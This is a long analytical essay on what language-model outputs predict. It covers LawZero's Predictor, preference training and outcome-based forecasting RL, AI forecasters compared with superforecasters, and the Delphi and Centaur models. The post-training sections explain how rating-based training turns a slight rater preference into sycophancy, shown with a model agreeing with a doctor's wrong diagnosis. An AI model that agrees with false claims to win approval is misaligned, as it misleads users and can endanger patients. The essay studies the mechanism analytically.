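Laboratory records exist for ammonia, but not for most things people want to ask about. In a 2026 interview, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that there are usually only communication acts (things people say or write) about psychology, history, society and what people want. Many of these contradict each other.

He replies that the system must assign a probability to the underlying claim even in these areas, so it gets practice in using factual syntax there. This practice does make the Predictor produce a number, but nobody can check it against a correct answer. We can test the number only by how well it helps to explain the records, and the swapped reliabilities show that a completely wrong number can explain them just as well.

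Bengio and colleagues fill this gap with two assumptions, which they describe as "empirical adequacy premises" and do not claim to have proved. One, factual latent dominance, is that with enough data the most probable explanations will typically include facts about the world as well as facts about who said what. The argument for it is that the state of the world causes people's beliefs, which cause what they say. For example, one fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of unconnected people write about the compound, whereas a model without that fact has to account for each statement separately.

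Bengio gives flat-Earthers as an example. Even if many people said that the Earth is flat, the better explanation for their statements would be that they hold false beliefs, because that would also fit the rest of the data about the planet.

This argument is convincing when many people have independently encountered the same fact, or when there is plenty of other evidence. It is weaker for beliefs that people learn from one another. "There is an ether" explains the physics books of 1900, but so does "physicists learned from their teachers that there is an ether". Without experimental results to distinguish the two explanations, a Bayesian system can at best divide its probability between them. That answer would be honest, but it might disappoint someone who hoped the system would see past the opinions of the time.

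The other assumption, adequate natural language semantics, is that statements in factual syntax have the same meaning in the Predictor as they do for the person asking. Bengio and colleagues argue that a latent variable with some other meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions of the same statement. When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio chose this assumption. He had arguments that the meanings wouldn't drift but could not completely rule out that they would.

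He suggested checking whether the latent variables mean what they would mean in a normal language model. This would catch a variable whose meaning had nothing to do with its words. It would less reliably catch one in which "X is true" has come to mean "informed people would agree that X", because the normal model learned its meanings from what people write. The paper proposes further tests, including pairs of questions that differ only in syntax, and factual questions on subjects that the data cover mostly through communication acts. Tests on these subjects would be the most informative but the hardest to mark, since few independently established answers exist.

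### Moral and contested claims

Some philosophers hold that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Recording these sentences as communication acts avoids that dispute, because everybody can agree whether someone said "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor would converge on moral truth, and they limit their argument for accuracy to claims with a determinate answer.

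The dispute comes back when deciding which claims get a latent variable. The paper gives "The Earth is flat" a variable for whether it is true, but not "Red is the best color", because it classes that as an expression of preference. Somebody still has to decide which of these "torture is wrong" resembles. If it gets a variable, the Predictor must assign a probability that it is true, although no measurement could show in which direction people err about it. If it doesn't, users can only ask who holds the view.

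Even an expression of preference can be awkward to record. The paper converts the remark about red into "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'" in one place and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" in another. People sometimes profess preferences they don't have, so the second version relies on an inference from what he said to what he likes, which the system was supposed to leave to the Predictor.

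LawZero explains that the Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a given moral principle without caring about the principle. The Predictor would be describing what the principle implies without endorsing it. For the advice to start lactulose early, the Predictor could likewise estimate the probability that early treatment shortens the confusion, but a person would have to decide whether that benefit is worth the side effects.

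LawZero plans to use the Predictor as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the probability of harm is too high. The designers have to specify what counts as harm, and Bengio thinks this should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one.

### What the system can't put into words

The Predictor might also represent something that it never expresses, like the theft in the vault example. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's latent variables are sentences that people can read and ask about. Its answer depends directly on the probabilities it assigns to these sentences, so a plausible explanation that didn't support the answer would be inconsistent and would raise the training loss. They accept that this covers only what the system can state in language and doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

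Bengio settles for a weaker guarantee. Given enough data and computing power, a confident "true" or "false" should be trustworthy, but the system might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. The paper defines failure using a tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.1, the Predictor fails on a statement when it assigns a probability above 95 per cent and the posterior is below 90 per cent, or when it assigns one below 5 per cent and the posterior is above 10 per cent.

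The proof that such failures become rare is short because it assumes the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior during training. It also measures the Predictor against the posterior, not the world. If the prior or the data make the posterior confidently wrong, a Predictor that repeats the mistake passes.

### Evidence so far

Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. Their proposal, like the one in the essay on referential text, is to train from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. But they suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data could provide early evidence.

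As of October 2026, no experiment with a model trained this way appears to have been published. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan is to begin with a "scrappy" system, and that the mathematics probably won't apply to it because it won't meet all the conditions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. A useful early test would be to repeat the false-document experiment with documents that attribute the false claim to an unreliable source, then check whether the claim's probability stays low when researchers ask about it in factual syntax.

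The nearest existing evidence comes from ordinary models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short sets of records and asked for several probabilities in separate conversations. In some items, up to three sources reported on a claim, each with a track record of checked reports. The models gave the probability of the claim, the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of the claim both if that source was careful and if it was careless. A coherent model's direct answer equals the average of its answers for the two cases, weighted by the probability of each, like the 80 per cent in the copying example.

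Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, at 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points each. The gap was 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the synthetic items that stated every probability. The gaps were much larger on claims with several connected parts and only verbal descriptions of reliability, such as "most sources are careful", reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

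Some of this gap was noise, because answers changed when Potash reworded the question. Asking several times and averaging the answers would reduce that noise. For four of the models, including Gemini and Haiku, part of the gap remained whatever the wording.

Every model also tended to be less accurate when its two answers were further apart. This is partly because two different answers to the same question can't both be right, but it makes the gap a useful warning when nobody has the correct answer. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, averaging over the possibilities came closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was more accurate overall. LawZero's objective would train a model to make the two answers agree, and none of these models had that training.

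The track records in these prompts also provided the anchored facts that most topics lack. A model could see how often each source had been right, so the results don't show whether it could learn this from a corpus of unverified claims. Coherence alone can't replace missing anchored facts. If the reliabilities are the wrong way round, the calculation about the three notes is consistent with every rule of probability but still gives a true claim a probability of 5 per cent.

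## How later training changes what is predicted

Few people use a base model directly. The assistants they use have also gone through post-training, and *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* says their outputs are no longer pure predictions, because they also steer. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but it often gives a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear. The model can still contain information about how people finish the joke, but its most probable next word no longer shows this.

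### Training on people's preferences

In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores for answers A and B translate into a probability that a person will choose A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. This is cross-entropy again, but the model is now predicting a person's approval, which is a judgement. If a rater prefers a false answer, the reward model's training treats that answer as correct.

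Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities, equal to a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. The best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A small β lets the scores change the model a great deal.

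### When raters can't check the answer

Suppose a doctor tells a language model that a patient's confusion must come from a sleeping pill, when the real cause is liver failure. Raters who check the doctor's claim always prefer that the model correct it, but 80 per cent of those who don't check prefer that the model agree. The table shows the best solution if the model agreed 20 per cent of the time before this training and β is 0.1.

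| Raters who check | Comparisons the agreeing answer wins | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 99% |
| 30% | 56% | 74% |
| 40% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.4% |

Training can therefore produce sycophancy even if every rater is honest and the model has the medical knowledge it needs. If the agreeing answer wins even a small majority of comparisons, training can turn that lead into a strong tendency to agree. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because real training seldom reaches the best solution and the reward model has to score many kinds of question at once.

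These results also bear on the argument in *The Case for Language Models Trained on Referential Text* that human ratings make models worse because the raters live in the same online environment as everyone else. Here, the amount of sycophancy depends on the share of raters who check the answers. Raising that share from 30 to 50 per cent almost eliminates the sycophancy, even if all the raters live in that environment. But checking is expensive, and for many questions no rater could do it.

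### Answers that a program or an event can check

Developers can also base the reward on something other than a rater's opinion. A proof checker can test each step of a mathematical proof, a test suite can run a program and check its output, and an event can show whether a forecast was right. Sutton and David Silver contrast rewards grounded in an agent's experience of its environment with rewards that come from human prejudgement. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a reply to them, quotes their complaint that training on human feedback gave human experts work that reinforcement learning would otherwise leave to the machine. For the confused patient, a reward based on recovery would be grounded in experience, whereas one based on a senior doctor's approval of the treatment plan would come from prejudgement.

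People still decide what to check. A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the theorem isn't the one someone meant to state, and a program can pass every test but fail on an input nobody thought to include. Someone also has to write each forecasting question and decide what counts as the event happening. People can make mistakes in these choices, but a rater's preference for a confident tone no longer affects the score.

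### What a token's probability means afterwards

In the ammonia reports, 66 per cent of the patients described had raised ammonia, so a perfect base model gave "elevated" a probability of 66 per cent. Suppose developers then train the model with a reward of 1 for naming the right level and 0 for naming the wrong one. The average reward is 0.66 for "elevated" and 0.34 for "normal". With β at 0.1, the formula for the best solution raises the probability of "elevated" to about 98 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new about ammonia and "elevated" is still right only 66 per cent of the time.

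This is probably part of why reinforcement learning made GPT-4's answer probabilities match its accuracy less closely, in the results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Rewarding correct answers trains a model to give its best guess instead of estimating a distribution, so its probabilities measure how consistently it will give that answer. Preference training can make them even harder to interpret. For example, the 74 per cent in the table about the sleeping pill doesn't measure how often people write such an answer, how many raters prefer it, or how likely the doctor is to be right.

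Developers can recover a useful confidence estimate by having the model write down its confidence and rewarding it for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that adding such a term to the reward improves both accuracy and calibration. This calibration applies to the written figure, so a model that writes "66 per cent" can be well calibrated even if it gives those tokens a probability close to 1.

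### Sutton's objection

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton claimed that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel disagreed, arguing first that a model has to build a picture of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton answered that people have a model of the world, but that mimicking people does not give a system one. He also objected that a language model has no ground truth, because nothing in a conversation shows what the right thing to say would have been.

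Patel pointed out that a model can predict what a user will probably say next if anyone asks it to. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said the answer was not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not change if the user said something else. Patel replied that next-token training consists of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton said that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response.

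Patel and Sutton seem to be describing different stages. During pretraining, the next token comes from the corpus, and an unexpected token does change the model's weights, so Patel is right about that stage. Once people are using the assistant, its weights ordinarily stay fixed. Patel observed that a model solving a mathematics problem can abandon a failed approach and start again, and an assistant can likewise revise its diagnosis when a doctor types in a surprising blood result. But the next doctor gets the same model as before. Patel summarised Sutton's position as the claim that language models can't learn on the job.

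Training on checked outcomes supplies the ground truth that Sutton says is missing. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case because it means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". So success with proof checkers doesn't answer his objection. Forecasting is a better test, because the training data can't contain the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

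### Training a model to forecast

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model with 14 billion parameters on questions about events whose outcomes were known. The model reads a question and gives a probability, p, that the event will happen. With y equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward is

R = −(p − y)²

The quantity without the minus sign is the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts. If the event's true probability is q, the average reward is

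−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. The model therefore does best on average by giving the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

The researchers also had to score replies that contained no usable probability. One scheme gave these a reward of −1, the same as for complete confidence in the wrong outcome, and another gave −0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50 per cent. Under either scheme, such a reply never earns more than a forecast of 50 per cent would.

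Training of this kind improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 per cent in earlier work, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Xu et al. mention a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

Each question resolves only once, so the reward for a single forecast can be misleading. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 per cent and the reward is the negative squared error. A forecast of 90 per cent gets an average reward of −0.25 and a forecast of 70 per cent gets −0.21, so the accurate forecast is better in the long run. But the overconfident forecast gets the higher reward 70 per cent of the time, because when the event happens it gets −0.01 and the accurate one gets −0.09. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises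 that outcome.

A model trained enough times on the same questions can push its forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* treats this as a likely sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. A model that had memorised the outcomes of the training questions would score perfectly on them with such forecasts, but would be useless on new questions. Stopping training early is one remedy.

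*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the ideal forecaster reports the true probability given the dated documents available at each step. The proof assumes that the forecaster gets no information about the outcome from any other source. The forecaster is predicting an event in the world, but its evidence is still what people wrote before a certain date. If no newspaper covered a strike vote, the ideal forecaster still has to allow for the possibility that one took place.

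All proper scoring rules favour the same ideal forecast, but training on them produces different models in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of them as rewards, using the same model, news questions and amount of training. The model trained on the Brier score was best at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The model trained on the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy applied to the event, had the smallest calibration error. Anyone who wants to take a stated 70 per cent at face value therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic reward.

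For questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who will win an election, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that a reward combining accuracy with the Brier score worked best. When a model has low confidence, being right makes little difference to its Brier reward, so that reward alone does little to encourage a search for the best guess on hard questions. The model trained with the combined reward answered "Unknown" in only about 4 per cent of samples and otherwise gave a guess and stated its confidence.

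### AI forecasters against people

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. A test of the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with parity, but also with a modest lead for either side.

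The humans made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those forecasts to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

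The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a newer contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A negative score means that the humans did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, which is again too close to zero to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

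An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with one of the AI entrants, compares such successes to exhibition results and says that top human forecasters already use AI for research. A general model with a simple set-up also did much worse than the specialised systems. A bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but only 33rd of the 54 entrants that answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

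Training on resolved events doesn't explain the accuracy of all these systems. Cassi's system combines several models with a procedure for breaking up questions and searching for news. Metaculus begins the prompt for its own bots by telling the model it is a professional forecaster at a job interview, and reminds it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This prompt is close to the indirect route Christiano described. Sutton's contrast between predicting people and predicting events is hard to maintain if predicting a good forecaster's reasoning is one way to predict events.

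### How much comes from the market price

A contract on a prediction market might pay a dollar if an event happens. If it trades at 36 cents, the traders collectively put the probability at about 36 per cent. The price is a human judgement about the event, and often a very good one. ForecastBench includes this price in the prompt for market questions, so a system could score well on them by repeating the traders' judgement.

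*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what copying would achieve. The benchmark's index for market questions is, in effect, 100 × (1 − √(Brier score)), adjusted for difficulty. The figures are from August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
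| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's leading system | 76.6 |

Without the market price in their prompts, the baseline models were barely better than a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent. When they were given the price, their forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself. This is strong evidence that their accuracy on market questions came from other people's estimates. But these models lacked the tools of the leading systems, and nobody has published the same test, with and without the price, for Cassi's system. A system that searches the web might do much better than 51.5 without the price in its prompt, although it might also find the price online.

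Of 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did better than the price. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had done well on much the same questions.

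Other evidence is mixed on whether models forecast independently or copy the crowd. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* on US interest-rate decisions only matched the market, after relying heavily on market trackers. But half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict, where there is usually no crowd forecast to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May. It considers them a less demanding test of judgement, because a model can quickly look up past frequencies, but they are a better test of whether a model can forecast without copying someone else.

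Trading profits would also be evidence, since nobody makes money by agreeing with the market price. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the history of the exchange, and newspapers rarely cover AI forecasters who lose money, so it is weak evidence of what they usually earn.

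### Forecasts that depend on what somebody does

The results from data questions and the Metaculus team contest are enough to reject Sutton's claim in its literal form. Systems built on language models can predict what will happen about as well as very good human forecasters, at least on the short-term questions these contests use.

In the interview with Patel, however, Sutton described a model of the world as a belief about what will follow if you take a given action, learned from everything you observe afterwards and not only from the reward. A model trained on resolved questions gets only one number for each question, usually about an event it did not influence. It also stops learning when training ends, so his objection about learning on the job still applies.

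Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies a similar gap on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if a particular party wins an election. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog's author that they expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

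Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show which action is best. Suppose doctors give lactulose mainly to the sickest patients, and 40 per cent of those who receive it are still confused two days later, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. A forecaster who reports these two figures will be perfectly calibrated and earn the best possible reward. A doctor who reads them as the effect of the drug will conclude that it doubles the risk of lasting confusion, even if it helps every patient who takes it. A trial that assigns the drug at random could correct this mistake, but more resolved questions about the same patients would not, because the forecasts are already right.

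## Models built to predict human judgement

Researchers build some models specifically to predict what people will think or choose, such as which gamble a person will take, how people in a country will answer a survey question, or what people will call rude or wrong. Reward models also belong to this family, since they predict a rater's approval. If most people get a logic puzzle wrong, a good model of this kind should predict the wrong answer. A forecaster that only repeats the market price, by contrast, adds nothing to what the traders already worked out.

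### Delphi

Delphi gives a short verdict on any situation a user describes. "Helping a friend" gets "It's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" gets "It's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it from a language model with 11 billion parameters (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They trained the model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

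On situations outside its training data, Delphi agreed with the crowd 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Only Delphi had trained on the crowd's answers, and GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples, so part of the gap came from unfamiliarity with the task. All these models are also old now. A more lasting result is that Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on 0.1 per cent of the examples, compared with 93.2 per cent after training on all of them. The underlying model had probably learned from ordinary text most of what it needed to predict the crowd's answers.

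Delphi made some mistakes that hardly any person would make. It accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It also rated committing genocide "if it creates jobs" as "okay". Other mistakes arose because it learned from the judgements of crowdworkers who were mainly educated white Americans. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka normal, although people there consider it unclean and offensive.

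The 92.8 per cent score also leaves out disagreement, because the test set has one label for each situation, chosen by majority vote. Suppose 60 people in 100 call a remark rude and 40 call it fine. A model that gives "rude" a probability of 99 per cent and a model that gives it 60 per cent both match the majority, so they score the same. Cross-entropy, averaged over all 100 answers, separates them. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.85 for the model at 99 per cent and 0.67 for the model at 60 per cent, which matches the split.

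### Centaur

In *Centaur*, a 2024 preprint that preceded a 2025 article in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on that text. The experiments include gambling tasks, memory tests and learning problems.

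The training used a cross-entropy loss computed only on the tokens that recorded participants' responses. Centaur received the instructions and the outcomes of earlier choices as input, but the loss did not score its predictions of them. Centaur is therefore much more purely a predictor of people than an ordinary language model is.

The team tested Centaur on the 10 per cent of participants whose data they had held back. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialist models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These penalties mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person actually made, compared with about 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialist models. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

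People in the same situation make different choices, so even a perfect predictor would have a penalty above zero. Without knowing how much those choices varied, nobody can tell from the 0.44 how much better a predictor could do.

Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. It was trained on a game about spaceships and still beat the specialist model when the same game was about magic carpets (0.51 against 0.61). The team deliberately left logic questions out of the training data, but Centaur still predicted people's answers to them, right or wrong, better than Llama did (a penalty of 1.65 against 1.92).

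In tests like the spaceship game, Centaur receives a real person's earlier choices before predicting the next one, which makes the task easier. Suppose somebody stays with the same slot machine on nine turns out of ten. A model that always repeats the last choice will be right 90 per cent of the time, but if it played by itself, it would never switch machines.

Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself in three tasks and reported that it behaved much like people. One was the horizon task, which varies the number of remaining turns to see how much people explore. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that on the same task, Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialist model, but when it played alone, the number of remaining turns did not affect its choices as it affects people's. The two findings may be compatible, because Binz and colleagues compared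 overall rewards and a general measure of exploration. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur kept to an old rule or abandoned a correct one more often than people did.

The horizon result matters to anyone who hopes to try out experiments on a model before recruiting participants, because an experiment usually measures the difference between two conditions. Centaur missed that difference here, even though it predicted individual choices well.

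Researchers also dispute what Centaur explains. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's developers treat the match in behaviour as a sign that the model and the mind work in similar ways. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, and that the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. The models that predicted orbits without Newton's law support this argument. Binz and colleagues have some other evidence, since Centaur's hidden states predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. But like a successful probe, this result shows only that the information is present in the hidden states.

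### Surveys without enough disagreement

To predict survey results, a model has to get the spread of answers right as well as the most common one. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's adults support a policy, and a researcher asks a model to answer as 1,000 different adults. If the model gives the most likely answer each time, all 1,000 may support the policy. Suppose an experiment then finds that reading a newspaper article raises support from 60 to 70 per cent. The same model would produce 100 per cent support with or without the article, so it would predict no effect.

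Post-training seems to push models towards this fault. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, made models' answers match the distribution of human answers less closely. It also made models give too few different answers to questions with many valid ones. Base models matched the human distributions better but followed instructions poorly, which makes it hard to give them a questionnaire.

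Preference training can narrow a model's answers in the same way that it produces sycophancy, by turning a small preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a base model answers "support" 60 per cent of the time and raters prefer that answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the trained model would answer "support" 92 per cent of the time. Simulating more respondents would not correct this error, because a larger sample only reduces random variation.

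Researchers often try to restore the variety by describing each respondent's age, sex or politics in the prompt. Sorensen's results suggest that such labels leave out a lot. He had a model infer a short written description of a person's values from some of their past judgements. These descriptions kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the judgements. Grouping people by their descriptions also predicted their answers far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups.

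Post-training can make a model usable without the narrowing. Sorensen also developed a form of post-training that uses more than 40 datasets, including tasks where people's answers vary. It improved both instruction-following and how well the model matched people's varied answers.

### From "people would call this wrong" to "this is wrong"

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the descriptive statement "people think abandoning babies is bad" from the prescriptive statement "abandoning babies is bad". They classify Delphi as descriptive because it learned from records of what people think. But it outputs "It's bad" rather than "People think it's bad".

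Their account of the main result has the same ambiguity. In the preprint, Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. The journal version gives the same figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels, which makes it clear that the standard is agreement with particular people. Its abstract also specifies that Delphi predicts the judgements of participants in the United States.

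Other people read the verdicts as Delphi's own. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the institute behind Delphi first promoted it as a "moral machine". Visitors soon got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal answers, and the website had a disclaimer within days. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* describes the outputs as "moral pronouncements". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested which moral theory Delphi was most aligned with. That is a reasonable question about patterns in the crowd's verdicts, but readers can easily mistake it for one about Delphi's convictions.

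Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no disclaimer can fix this. A moral judgement ranks actions or states of the world as better or worse, so a system that produces one is prescriptive, whatever its developers intended. They add that even a very accurate model could only reproduce what a poll of the same population would have found at the time. In their view, polls are no substitute for ethics because societies change their moral views through debate and dissent. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe.

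Jiang and colleagues reply that readers can interpret Delphi's outputs in the same way as the results of the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from many countries since 1981. The survey's researchers publish the most common answers without endorsing them.

The comparison works better for Delphi's training data than for its answers. A survey report names the population and gives percentages, whereas an answer like "It's wrong" does neither. If Delphi answered "about 85 per cent of American crowdworkers would call this wrong", the comparison would be fair, and Talat and colleagues' argument would fail because that sentence ranks nothing. They are right about the sentences Delphi produces, but they go too far when they extend their argument to any model that predicts moral verdicts. They themselves accept that such data might help describe a population's ethics, if researchers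 checked the approach against surveys and other established methods.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against a moral standard they chose themselves. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3 per cent of these statements, and the researchers counted each failure as bias. But if the crowdworkers had the same prejudices, a perfect predictor of their answers would fail this test too. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failures fell to 0.2 per cent, so some of Delphi's original answers may have described how the world treats poor people.

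A later version of Delphi includes explicit moral rules such as "do not kill". Its accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on morally charged trick questions but fell by 2.0 per cent on the ordinary test. The rules are useful to someone who wants acceptable verdicts, but they made Delphi slightly worse at predicting how the crowd judges everyday situations.

### What a perfect predictor would settle

Talat and colleagues criticize Delphi's training data for mixing moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. The larger difficulty is that the value of perfectly predicting what people would say depends on the kind of question.

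In medicine, a judgement is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the judgement. Suppose 30 of 100 confused patients have hepatic encephalopathy, and doctors diagnose it in 24 of those 30 and, mistakenly, in 7 of the other 70. A model that predicts these diagnoses perfectly picks out the same 31 patients and misses the 6 that the doctors missed. A patient it picks out has a 24 in 31, or 77 per cent, chance of having the condition. Improving on 77 per cent requires better doctors or other evidence, such as what happened to the patients.

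Language is different because speakers' judgements partly determine the facts about it. Many people in the American South accept the sentence "I might could help you", which most other English speakers reject. If speakers of the dialect generally accept it, it is acceptable in that dialect, and no laboratory result could show that they are all mistaken. A single speaker can still be wrong, perhaps because they are tired or because a teacher once forbade the phrase. But a perfect predictor of the community's settled judgements would leave nothing further to find out about which sentences are acceptable in the dialect.

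The same goes for whether a remark offends a group. If 70 of its 100 members would take offence, the remark offends most of the group, whatever the speaker intended. Whether they ought to take offence is a separate, moral question. The model must also predict the judgement of the right people. When Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, it may have predicted American crowdworkers' judgement perfectly, but their opinion doesn't determine what is rude in India. Predicting Americans instead of Indians answers a different question, unlike replacing one group of doctors with another, which changes how good the evidence is.

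Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them, and anti-realists deny this. Jiang and colleagues take no side, but they suggest that if realists are right, combining many people's judgements might approach the moral truth, just as the average of many guesses can come close to the number of marbles in a jar. Talat and colleagues reject a similar comparison with guessing the weight of an ox, because there is no way to check moral judgements as one can check the guesses by weighing the ox.

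The check matters because averaging many guesses reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a jar contains 1,000 marbles and individual guesses typically miss by 300, in random directions. The average of 900 independent guesses will typically miss by only 300/√900, or 10. But if the shape of the jar also makes everybody guess 150 too high, the average will settle near 1,150, however many people take part. Someone can discover this error by counting the marbles, but no similar count could have shown that the many people who once defended slavery were wrong.

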